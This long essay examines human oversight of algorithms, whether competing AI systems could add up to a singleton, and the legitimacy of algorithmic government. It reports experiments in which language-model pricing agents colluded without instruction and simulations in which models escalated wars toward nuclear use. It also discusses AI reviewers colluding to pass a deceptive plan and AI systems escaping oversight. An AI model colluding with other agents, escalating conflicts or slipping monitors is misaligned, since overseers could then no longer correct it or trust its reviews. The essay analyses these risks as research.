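No comparable law applies to armies. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026).

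The later promise covers far more decisions but requires less, since an officer who approves a list of targets in 30 seconds is "involved" in the decision but hardly in control of it. Speed is also one of the main reasons for using AI in war. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American command project that uses AI to sort incoming information and speed up commanders' decisions, and is also meant to connect with nuclear command systems. They cite 2024 simulations in which five language models, playing the leaders of rival countries, sometimes escalated a conflict suddenly and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons. A human who had to approve each step would be a safeguard only if they could recognise bad advice in the time available.

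### Whether overseers catch mistakes

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise algorithms. He concluded from the research that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He also warned that the policies can make governments more willing to use faulty systems, because people assume someone is checking them.

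The chatbot experiments mostly support him. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 people, half had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. The time limit made them less accurate overall, but they followed the chatbot's wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 percent). Giving an overseer more time may therefore do little by itself to prevent this kind of error. Money and immediate feedback together doubled the share of the chatbot's errors that people caught, but only to 42 percent.

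If a second reviewer also caught 42 percent of the errors, and the two failed independently, both would miss about 34 percent (0.58 × 0.58), so together they would catch about 66 percent. They would probably catch fewer, because the same plausible mistake is likely to fool both of them.

Better algorithms can also make the overseer's job harder. An officer who reviews 100 loans a day would see ten mistakes a day from a program that is wrong 10 percent of the time. If the program is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the officer would see one mistake every ten days, and may have stopped looking by then. Customers are still better off with the more accurate program, but the officer is less able to notice if it suddenly gets worse.

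Oversight has worked under better conditions. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a computed risk score to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made the program show wrong scores for some calls. The staff did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where overruling it needed a supervisor's approval.

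Unlike the people answering questions about films, these workers had information of their own. They had the details of each report, could look up the family's records, and knew from experience what a dangerous case looked like. This suggests that overseers need some independent way to judge a case, an ability they gradually lose if the machine makes all the decisions. A law requiring a human signature can't give them that ability, but requiring staff to decide some cases without seeing the score might help preserve it.

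### Frequent use and loss of control

How often people use an algorithm is a poor measure of whether they control it. A driver who follows a navigation app every day can still read the road signs. An Australian who dealt with Robodebt only once had far less control, but would hardly appear in statistics on algorithm use. Gallup's survey and Anthropic's counts of approved actions would look much the same whether or not people could easily stop using AI.

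A better test is to take the tool away, as Italy's data protection authority did in spring 2023 when it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from operating in the country. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. However, the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also rose in Italy, so some programmers may have recovered by going back to ChatGPT.

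Programmers had been using ChatGPT for only four months at that point, and they do far more of their work with AI now. A similar ban today would probably disrupt much more, and it would be a fairer test if nobody could evade it. It would show how much people would have to give up to take their decisions back, which neither surveys nor laboratory experiments have measured. Even a severe disruption would not prove that machines had taken control, because people can choose to bear large losses for a while.

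## Whether many algorithms would add up to a singleton

Even if people lost the ability to take their decisions back, the world might or might not be a singleton. All four combinations are possible:

| | People decide | Algorithms decide |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A democratic world republic | A ruling superintelligence |
| No singleton | Today's states | Competing institutions run by algorithms |

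Algorithms can take over decisions from humans without changing whether the world has a singleton. If the parliament of a world republic handed taxation to an algorithm, then defence and finally the drafting of laws, algorithms would end up in charge, but there would be a singleton throughout. Today's states and companies could hand over their decisions in the same way, as in gradual disempowerment, and still be rivals afterwards.

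Competing institutions run by algorithms are the hardest of the four to picture. According to the *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge thinks people roughly know what to expect from a singleton but have "no real clue" about a world of many AIs. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group as Grace's earlier summaries, describes Bostrom's version, in which AI minds compete for work and biological humans may be very poor and live on savings or state subsidies. The summary calls such poverty unlikely if people own some capital, keep most of it safe from theft and don't multiply too fast, though they would still be living off an economy they did not run.

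For a world of many decision-making algorithms to count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, something in it must produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour on a world scale, be able to stop any challenger, and control major features such as taxation and territory. Whether the algorithms meet these conditions depends on how they are related to one another.

### Rivals and copies

A world of ten blocs, each run by its own AI system with the goal of making that bloc richer and safer, would fail all three tests for a singleton. The systems would work against one another, none could disarm the rest, and the borders between blocs would depend on their struggles rather than on any agency's plan. Life within a bloc might still feel much like life in a singleton, because its system could plan the economy, put down revolts and set taxes.

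Competition would determine which blocs grew and which disappeared, but it is not an agency even in Bostrom's broad sense, because it can't compare two futures and take steps towards the better one.

People describing an orderly world of rivals can easily assume a supreme agency without noticing. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a reader proposed that each family of copied minds should have a fixed number of votes and support its own members. The proposal assumed an authority strong enough to prevent crimes between families, and another reader pointed out that this led back to a singleton.

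Now suppose that all ten blocs use copies of the same model. Identical code does not guarantee a common goal. If every copy has the goal "make my bloc richer", their goals conflict because each copy is trying to enrich a different bloc. Similarly, two copies of one model could negotiate the price of a house, one trying to raise it for the seller and the other trying to lower it for the buyer.

The copies would have a common goal if they all wanted the same state of the world, such as an Earth covered in forest, or if they all obeyed the same person. *AGIs as collectives* suggests that it may be useful to think of a group of cooperating AI systems as a single AI. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, argued in a 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that copies loyal to one person could profitably run much larger parts of the economy than companies do now.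 If such copies also ran the armies, they could pass all three tests. The world would then be a singleton in which one person still made the decisions.

Whether the copies add up to a singleton also depends on who can update them. A developer that could change the goals of every copy at once, including those in charge of armies, might already have the powers of a singleton, even if it had never used them.

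### Different models with similar answers

Models from different companies can behave alike because developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. Researchers call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organisations rely on the same or very similar algorithms, by analogy with farmers who all plant one crop. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look like the best choice to each organisation but leave society worse off than less precise, independent judgements would. This happens because the organisations make the same mistakes.

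In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

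Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked people at random, 0.3 percent (0.75<sup>20</sup>) would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of these shared rejections may be justified, since 20 good recruiters would also reject many of the same unsuitable people. But an applicant whom the models misjudge could get no interviews, even though no one had decided to exclude them.

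A second opinion is less valuable when forecasters make similar errors. For *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 568 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

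If *k* forecasters are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of *r*, then averaging their forecasts multiplies the typical error by √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*). With three forecasters, the typical error falls by 32 percent if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 8 percent if it is 0.77.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference, because Spiro took the human range from earlier research and did not measure it on the same questions. An event that surprises everyone makes all forecasts err in the same direction, whether people or models made them. The three models are also much weaker than the best ones now available.

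Models can also look more alike than they are because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 90 percent of easy questions and 10 percent of hard ones right, and half of the questions are easy. They will both be right or both be wrong on 82 percent of the questions (0.9² + 0.1²), even if they have nothing in common except that the same questions are hard for both. Someone who knew only that each model is right half the time might expect 50 percent.

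*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) adjusted for question difficulty in data from the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed less than expected. However, this adjustment can also hide real similarity, because questions that fall into a blind spot shared by all the models just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed unrelated when Jo and colleagues compared them only with one another, but their similarity emerged as the comparison expanded to include other companies' models.

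There is a similar dispute about writing. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) asked models open-ended questions and used software to score how close their answers were in meaning. The average similarity between different models' answers was 71 to 82 percent, compared with 10 to 20 percent for unrelated answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 percent of pairs of answers with different ideas scored above 80 for similarity. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. For example, when they asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5 percent of the answers compared it to a river. But changing the prompt reliably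 made the answers more varied, so users have some control over this kind of sameness.

None of these studies measured whether the models had the same goals, and similar mistakes are poor evidence that they did. Two chess programs with the same blind spot will overlook the same move, but each will still try to beat the other. People with the same goal can also act differently. A search party is more likely to find a missing child if its members look in different places.

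A world of similar models would therefore fail the first test unless the models shared goals as well as habits. It would also fail the second, because if a twenty-first employer hired the people all the others had rejected, the other employers' models could not stop it and would usually have no reason to try. Similarity could even help a challenger, since a trick that fooled one model might fool them all.

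If the models did share goals, they might resemble Bostrom's singleton of converging values, as long as they also acted together against defectors.

### Whether AIs could agree more easily than people

Rival systems with different goals might still form a singleton by making agreements that none could break. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs that want to cooperate with two corporations, which can either trade or merge. Trading requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, while merging makes it harder to keep managers working in the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might be much more attractive to AIs, because they could create a third AI to pursue a combination of their goals.

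Suppose two equally strong AIs could fight over 100 units of land, and a war would ruin 20 units. Each would have an even chance of winning the remaining 80, so each could expect 40 on average. If they instead built a successor that devoted half the land to each AI's goal, each would get 50.

The outcome of the merger would depend on its terms. Suppose one AI wants trees and the other wants solar panels, and a hectare has room for 400 trees or 2,000 panels. A successor that valued one tree as much as one panel would cover everything in panels. The two AIs would have to agree to weight the goals differently or fix each goal's share of the land, and each would push for better terms. They would also have to check that the successor had the agreed goals, which could be difficult if those goals were spread across a huge neural network.

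Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a way for rivals to trust each other without merging. Shulman imagined groups of copied human minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. The group could test one saved mind exhaustively, make as many copies as it needed, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its values had time to change. Billions of copies could staff an army or a police force, with perhaps one for every other resident.

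Two hostile states run by such groups could each contribute copies to a joint inspection team. The inspectors would see everything but could send only short, public messages. Afterwards they would return to their saved state and forget what they had seen. States can refuse inspectors for fear of leaked secrets, and this would remove that fear. Shulman argued that a larger version of the scheme could unite many groups into a global singleton.

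The plan depends on minds that accept their own deletion, and Shulman was writing about copies of people, not language models. But most software can be copied, tested and restored. Both sides would still need to trust the computers running the inspectors.

A coalition of this kind, like any permanent alliance, would pass the tests if it included every major power and its agreements covered more than one narrow subject. It could then act on common goals, detect challengers early, and set taxes or borders if its members agreed.

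Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputes that advanced AI systems would naturally join forces. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that designers can make collusion very difficult. Collusion is harder when there are many systems with different histories and opposed objectives, when they can't communicate freely, when they make one-off decisions and know little about one another's situation, and when a single defector would ruin the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a 2025 article that reprints the argument, recommends that competing AI systems propose and criticise plans while people choose between them.

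Suppose ten AI reviewers check a deceptive plan, and each has a 30 percent chance of reporting it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 97 percent (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). If all ten are copies that behave identically, the chance is only 30 percent. The research on similar models is therefore relevant to collusion, even though it offers little evidence about goals, because reviewers with the same blind spots provide less protection than the same number of independent ones.

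Drexler's argument is strongest for systems that one careful organisation designs as a whole. In an open economy, nobody would be in charge of keeping the systems apart. Companies would want their AIs to communicate, deal with the same partners repeatedly and remember how those partners had behaved, which would all make collusion easier. Very capable systems might also find ways to cooperate that their designers had not anticipated. Drexler shows that people could prevent much collusion, but only if they chose to and kept enforcing that choice.

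### Experiments with AI sellers

Researchers have tested for a simple form of collusion by letting language models set prices. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues found that AI sellers reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. In later experiments, researchers varied the sellers to see what would stop this.

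In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) studied collusion between AI sellers, mostly using versions of the model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" sellers to maximise long-term profits and "impatient" ones to care about immediate profits.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22 percent |
| One patient, one impatient | 10 percent |
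| Two with unequal access to price data | 7 percent |
| Two patient, of different model sizes | 21 percent |
| Three patient | 36 percent |
| Four patient | 11 percent |
| Five patient | 3 percent |

Most of these results fit Drexler's conditions, since collusion weakened when the sellers had different aims or information and when there were more than three of them. But using models of different sizes barely changed the final price. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

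In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) used four sellers and the cheapest current models from four companies. The sellers could not communicate, but each saw the prices from the last 20 rounds. Each seller earned 0.08 per round when all charged the competitive price of 1.33, and 0.20 when all charged the monopoly price of 2.05. If one seller cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05, it would earn 0.34 and the others would earn 0.08 each. High prices could therefore last only if the sellers did not undercut one another.

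Four copies of Claude captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from collusion, four copies of Gemini 72 percent, and four copies of DeepSeek 24 percent. Four copies of GPT captured none, because their prices drifted so high that they lost customers. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion, although a market with one copy of each model was less collusive than the average market of identical sellers. Two copies of GPT among the four sellers were enough to stop any market from settling.

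So neither using several companies' models nor having four sellers guarantees that AIs won't collude. But these experiments are far from showing a singleton. Each AI was still trying to maximise its own firm's profit, and nothing bound it to keep its price high. The sellers controlled one price and could not have stopped a new competitor from undercutting them. They could also see every price cut in the next round, whereas rival states can hide a weapons programme for years. The experiments are good evidence that AIs can coordinate without talking, but they didn't test whether AIs could make the permanent agreements that Dai and Shulman had in mind.

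### Steered by someone or by no one

A world of competing algorithms also raises the question of whether anyone is choosing where it goes. *The Choice Transition* (Cotton-Barratt and Douglas, 2024) describes history as a series of forces, most of which had no foresight. Physics gave rise to life, and biological evolution gave rise to human culture, without any planning. People can plan, but mainly on a small or medium scale. They can organise a vaccination campaign, but nobody set out to create factory farming as a whole. It grew out of market forces and millions of separate choices to eat meat, and many people find the result repugnant.

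The choice transition would occur if some powerful agent or coalition became able to steer events on the largest scale. It would have to foresee how new forces might arise, care about the long term, and coordinate well enough to act on its plans. From then on, a new force could gain great influence only if that agent or coalition had accepted it. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think such a transition is very likely at some point and would probably be permanent.

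A singleton and a choice transition often go together, but neither requires the other. A world republic that planned only for the next election would be a singleton, yet it might let algorithms take over its decisions one by one without ever choosing that outcome. Conversely, many independent groups could complete the transition together if they reliably prevented large changes that none of them wanted, even if they failed to resolve smaller disputes.

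AI could make steering easier by improving forecasts and helping people negotiate. It could also make steering harder by intensifying competition, since a company run by AI might grow fast enough to take all the customers from a company that put its owners' values ahead of profit. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect such systems would usually still work for someone, who could eventually see the danger and make an agreement with the people behind the other systems. But they accept that such an agreement might never happen if too many of the systems escaped oversight.

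A reader of *The Choice Transition* objected that permanent steering would mean controlling all competition forever, including competition between ideas within the steering agency. Learning involves trying variations and keeping what works, so an agency that wanted to keep learning could never eliminate competition. This is a good reason to doubt that any transition would last forever, but a few centuries of steering could still determine a great deal.

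For people who no longer made their own decisions, a steered world could be better or worse than an unsteered one. A cruel ruler might deliberately make life terrible, but people could at least try to persuade or bargain with it. If the ten AIs in the blocs example were caught in an arms race that nobody was steering, persuading one of them would achieve very little. Making every AI obey its owner would not be enough either, because the owners would then be in the same race.

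## Whether better decisions would justify the loss of choice

Even if algorithms decided well and worked for everyone, people might still lose something by handing over their decisions. Suppose a city spends 500 million dollars a year, and every December its residents rate the results, giving most weight to whatever matters most to them. The elected council's budgets averaged 60 points out of 100. An algorithm then took over, and its budgets have averaged 70. This year it closed the library in one district and spent the money on drains in another. Its developers can show that its budgets have worked, but nobody can explain why it closed that library, because the choice depended on too many small effects for a person to follow.

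Pure instrumentalists hold that results alone determine whether a public decision is legitimate, meaning whether a government has the right to impose it. The residents rated the algorithm's results higher than the council's, so on this view the algorithm has the stronger claim to write the budget, and the residents have no grounds for complaint.

People may also care less about having a say for its own sake than they seem to. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task and paid 30 percent of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay extra for a say in who received the tax; otherwise, chance decided. The more influence they could have, the more they paid. But most also believed, correctly, that the others would choose organisations they liked too. Engel concludes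 that they wanted a say mainly to get the money where they wanted it. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have given up their say to something that knew their wishes, because the only alternative was a random draw.

However, an average can rise even when some people become much worse off. If the city has ten districts of equal size, its average could rise from 60 to 70 because nine districts gained 15 points each and the tenth lost 35. People in the tenth district would want to know whether they were losing for a good reason or because of a mistake, and nobody could tell them.

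### Danaher's threat of algocracy

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. No machine has to seize power. A tax office that lets an algorithm choose whom to audit is partly algocratic, even if officials sign every letter. Danaher accepts that results matter, but not that they are all that matters, since cruelty to witnesses would be wrong even if it made verdicts more accurate. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

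1. Legitimate public decision-making must allow people to take part in it and understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. This reliance therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

The first premise rests on the moral equality of citizens. Governments can force people to obey, so Danaher thinks they owe people more than an assurance that the system works. People must be able to examine the factors behind a decision, though they don't need to know every line of code. In the city, "this budget will raise your ratings" would not be enough. The tenth district would need to know, for example, whether its library closed because few people used it or because another one was close by.

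The second premise depends on the difference between hidden and opaque procedures. If the city used a simple formula but kept it secret, publishing the formula would solve the problem. If the procedure were opaque, people still couldn't understand it after it was published. Danaher's example is Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the algorithm's directions.

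Danaher gives three reasons why governments can't easily switch to algorithms that people understand. Companies and agencies want to keep their code secret. Systems that learn their own rules from data are hard to interpret, and making them clearer may make them less useful. Programs also build on other programs, so it may be impossible to trace a result even if each part is clear. Today's language models can write equally fluent justifications for a budget and its opposite, so residents still wouldn't know the real reason for the budget they got.

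Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, objects that opacity makes a government illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the relevant sense, so Volkov concludes that the case against algocracy needs a new basis. One possible basis in the city is that the council still has duties, and it chose an algorithm that leaves it unable to explain its own budget.

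Another difficulty is that most people know little about government. *Legitimacy and automated decisions* examines Danaher's argument in light of research on what voters and policymakers can be expected to know, and finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms anyway. Few residents could have explained the old council's budget either. If legitimacy required everyone to understand every decision, no government would be legitimate. Danaher's premise is more plausible if it requires only that a journalist, a judge or a determined resident could find out the reasons for a decision. The council's budget would probably pass this weaker test, but the algorithm's would not.

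### Estlund on expertise and authority

Danaher modelled his argument on one against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), the philosopher David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but denies that this gives them the right to rule. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he put the objection as "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, Catholics would have the right to rule everyone else as long as Catholicism was true.

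Estlund requires that nobody subject to a political authority have reasonable grounds to reject its justification. Doubting that a particular group is wise is often a reasonable ground, while wanting to be king is not. He tests this on John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. Estlund accepts that education helps people govern, but educated people might also be richer than average, or share some prejudice that cancels out the benefit. A government could give the extra votes to a sample of them balanced by race, class and gender, but someone could still reasonably suspect a bias that nobody had thought to measure.

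Residents could have similar doubts about the algorithm. Perhaps the library mattered most to children, who don't fill in the ratings. An AI system's values may also differ from the residents'. Engel reports an experiment in which four leading language models faced moral dilemmas, including whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. Claude was very reluctant to sacrifice one person, while the other three did so readily. A city choosing between such models would also be choosing between values. But the city could test an algorithm on thousands of invented budgets, which it could hardly do with a class of voters.

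Danaher sets these suspicions aside and borrows Estlund's requirement that people have access to the reasons for a decision. He thinks algorithms are even more likely than human experts to fail to meet it.

Estlund's critics argue that he asks too much. According to Thomas Mulligan, objections like his would be fatal to democracy and every other plausible form of government. In a democracy, for example, a resident could reasonably doubt that most of the neighbours are wise. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others, a reply the economist Bryan Caplan discusses in Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. On this view, ignorance might take away a right to rule even if expertise doesn't create one. These replies show that democracy needs a justification too, but they don't justify rule by algorithm.

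Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, suggests that experts might not deserve more power for a more practical reason, because the available options may depend on who decides. Residents might volunteer to run a reading room if they had voted to close their library, but refuse if an algorithm had closed it. A less skilled decision-maker with better options could then get better results. The city's ratings would already reflect this, but it matters more when people are only predicting that an algorithm will do better.

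### Resistance and accommodation

One response to the threat is resistance, or refusing to use such systems. Danaher doubts this would work everywhere, because data-collecting technology is already part of daily life and people barely notice it. He also doubts it would be right, because an understaffed tax agency could use algorithms to catch more evaders, and a carefully designed system might be less prejudiced than the officials it replaced. If the city gave up its algorithm, its residents would understand their budget better but get worse services.

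The other response is accommodation, which keeps the algorithms but tries to preserve people's role. Danaher considers four versions.

| Proposal | How it would help | Danaher's doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | People could check and reverse decisions | Reviewers may not understand the algorithm, or only a few experts may |
| Better human minds | Drugs or implants would improve understanding | Modest improvements would not be enough |
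| Watching the authorities | Citizens would record what officials do | Recordings don't explain an algorithm's reasoning |
| Partnership with AI | Each citizen's own AI would interpret the government's | People would depend on whoever built it, and might simply obey it |

Danaher's example of partnership is chess played by teams of people and computers. Very strong players could weaken their teams by overruling the computer too often. Citizens with AI partners might similarly do best by deferring to them. They would then receive good decisions that they neither understood nor shaped, a condition Danaher calls moral patiency. Fusing minds with machines might avoid this, but he finds the idea too speculative to rely on.

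Danaher's best hope is that the law would restrict governments to algorithms that the most capable people could review, while enhancement or AI partners would bring everyone else up to their level. He doubts that everyone else could catch up in time. The legal restriction also has a problem, since reviewers often miss an algorithm's mistakes even when they have the authority to correct them.

Explanations can create dependence too. The city might tell residents that the library would have stayed open with 200 more visitors a week, but they would have to take an expert's word for it. *Beyond transparency* therefore recommends explanations that help the public scrutinise power and assign responsibility. Even if nobody understood the algorithm, the city could say who chose the rating system, who approved the budget and who could reverse it. Residents of the tenth district would then know whom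 to hold responsible for closing their library, though not why it was closed.

### Hughes and the value of disobedience

In *Algorithms and Posthuman Governance* (2018), the sociologist James Hughes thinks critics exaggerate the difference between algorithms and human institutions. He considers a bureaucracy already a kind of algorithm, because its officials follow rules step by step. Automation only removes the officials and the paper. He adds that software can be fairer, citing a hiring algorithm that selected 26 percent more African Americans and Hispanics than people did, but admits that sentencing algorithms have been less successful because their data reflect a racist society.

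Hughes cares most about who controls the system. He wants free elections, freedom to investigate and publish, and better digital tools for citizens. His examples include an app that alerts people in Helsinki to city decisions that concern them and a chatbot that overturned 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York. He expects people to eventually connect their brains to computers to keep up with automated government.

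His comparison with bureaucracy works well for rules that people can read. If an official refuses a housing application because the applicant earns too much, the applicant can check the income limit and argue that it is unfair. The city's algorithm has no such rule for people to check or dispute. Hughes's tools would help residents organise against the library's closure, but to understand the decision they might need the enhanced minds that Danaher doubts will arrive in time.

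Officials can also disobey. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracy depends on people inside government who object, delay and talk back. He reserves "algocracy" for algorithms that support liberal democratic institutions and calls a government without this resistance an "algoarchy". Having employees sit alone and click "approve" would not prevent an algoarchy. Better algorithms would make the problem worse, because governments would want to use them in more places. In the city, a budget officer might have warned the council that pupils had nowhere else to study, or quietly delayed the closure.

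Friction protects bad practices as well as good ones, since corrupt officials can also cause delays. Albania announced that an AI system would award all its public contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to prevent corruption. Livermore thinks this may be defensible, although contracts also help local officials build alliances that can challenge a government. The plan has since become more modest, with technology supporting every step while people continue to make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* by Albania's Media and Information Agency. Prime Minister Edi Rama still expects the system, called Diella, to oversee how officials examine and evaluate bids. Whether officials keep a real choice will depend largely on how easily they can depart from its advice.

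### Doctors, courts and central banks

People already accept many decisions they can't understand. Patients take drugs without knowing their chemistry, courts apply laws that few people have read, and central banks set interest rates using complicated models. If this is acceptable, perhaps the city's algorithm is too.

The comparison with doctors fails mainly because patients can refuse treatment or see someone else, whereas nobody can opt out of the city's budget. *Authority and Expertise* points to another difference. An expert's instructions are useful only if following them is easier than working out the answer oneself. People who disagree about political aims may have reason to follow different experts, so no expert has authority over all of them. The residents' ratings partly solve this by giving the algorithm their own aims, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one resident's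 wish for parks against another's wish for roads.

Courts usually publish their reasons, and a losing party can appeal by showing that a reason was mistaken. Juries generally don't explain their verdicts, but jurors are ordinary citizens, and the public can normally hear the same evidence. This participation partly makes up for the lack of explanation. The city's algorithm neither explains its decisions nor lets citizens take part in them.

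Central banks are the closest comparison to an algorithm that makes public decisions. Their unelected officials make technical decisions that affect everyone, but elected politicians usually give them a narrow goal, such as low inflation, and the officials have to answer questions about how they pursue it. An algorithm that only scheduled road repairs would be much more like a central bank than one that set a city's budget, because setting a budget involves choosing between goals, such as funding libraries and preventing flooded basements.

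Danaher agrees that people already defer to experts, but considers this a compromise they should overcome if they can. He also warns that algorithms may widen the gap between experts and everyone else. Both points are reasonable, but if large benefits can justify deferring to experts, they may sometimes justify deferring to an algorithm.

### The value of deciding for oneself

Many decisions affect mainly the person who makes them. Even if an algorithm were better than someone at choosing their career, they could ignore its advice, so it would have no authority over them. But they might still lose something by always following it. A woman who becomes a nurse because she cares about the work has expressed something about herself, even if she would have been slightly happier as an engineer.

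A person whose decisions were made by an algorithm would also lose practice in making them. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that judgement, like a muscle, improves only with use. Research on AI assistance gives this some support, though mostly for particular tasks and over short periods. Practice matters even if the algorithm always chooses well, because people need judgement to know whether to keep trusting it.

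This doesn't mean that people should make every decision themselves. The philosopher Andreas Schmidt rejects the view that extra choice stops being important at about the level that well-off people in rich countries already have. He argues that choice, like money, is useful even before we know what we will want to use it for. People's values change, and they learn by trying things and by watching others live differently. Someone in 1982 might have thought that northern Europeans had enough options, but that level would seem too low today.

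A common objection to giving people more options is that too many make them anxious or unable to decide. Schmidt cites a review of 50 studies in which the average effect of having more options was close to zero, with harm in some studies and benefits in others. People who dislike choosing can also let someone else do it. If a person faces hundreds of health insurance plans, an expert who can pick out ten good ones gives them more freedom, as long as they can still look at the rest. An algorithm could do the same and leave them more time for decisions they care about.

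Delegating a decision to an algorithm adds to people's freedom only while they can take the decision back. Schmidt measures freedom over a whole life, so the option to smoke can reduce it by leading to addiction and an early death. Similarly, someone who lets an algorithm choose their insurance until they can't tell a good plan from a bad one may have the same legal rights but less freedom, because Schmidt counts only what people are actually able to do.

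### If residents could vote the algorithm out

Suppose the city's residents approved the algorithm in a referendum and vote every four years on whether to keep it. This largely answers Estlund's question about what makes it boss, because it has the job by their choice and not merely because it knows best. Estlund is not sure he would reject the extra power of judges and appointed officials. Engel also holds that a democratic government remains legitimate only if it can lose office.

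The vote does less to meet Danaher's requirement. Residents would help choose who writes the budget, but they still couldn't understand or argue about its contents. The vote would also do little for the tenth district, since the other nine have good reason to keep the algorithm. An elected council can sacrifice a district too, but its members have to defend their decision in public, and the district may be able to show that their reasons are false. The city could offer some protection by guaranteeing every district a minimum level of services, a rule that anyone could understand and that the algorithm would have to follow. If the guarantee lowered the average from 70 to 68, residents would still be much better off than under the old council.

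The vote would also be of little use if the city had dismissed everyone who could write a budget, because removing the algorithm would then leave no working government. To prevent this, the city would have to keep some experienced staff and own the data rather than let the developer own it.

It could also let residents spend part of the money themselves. Albuquerque has joined more than 7,000 cities worldwide that do this, as Frederick (2026) reports in *Participatory budgeting moves beyond the pilot stage in Albuquerque*. If the residents in the example controlled a tenth of the budget, or 50 million dollars, they would keep practising how to make spending decisions and could compare their results with the algorithm's. Even if their tenth scored only 60, the overall average would fall by one point, to 69.

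How the vote works matters too. If the algorithm's authority ended after four years unless residents renewed it, its supporters would have to make their case each time. If its authority continued by default, it might last only because nobody organised a campaign against it. A developer whose contract depended on winning the vote might also design the algorithm to favour popular projects just beforehand. Politicians do this as well, but it would be harder to detect in a budget that nobody could explain.

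With these safeguards, the city would have a good case for using the algorithm. Its residents would give up some understanding in return for better services, and they could change their minds. The same bargain would be much harder to justify under a singleton, because people could not move away or learn from a neighbor, as residents of a badly run city can.
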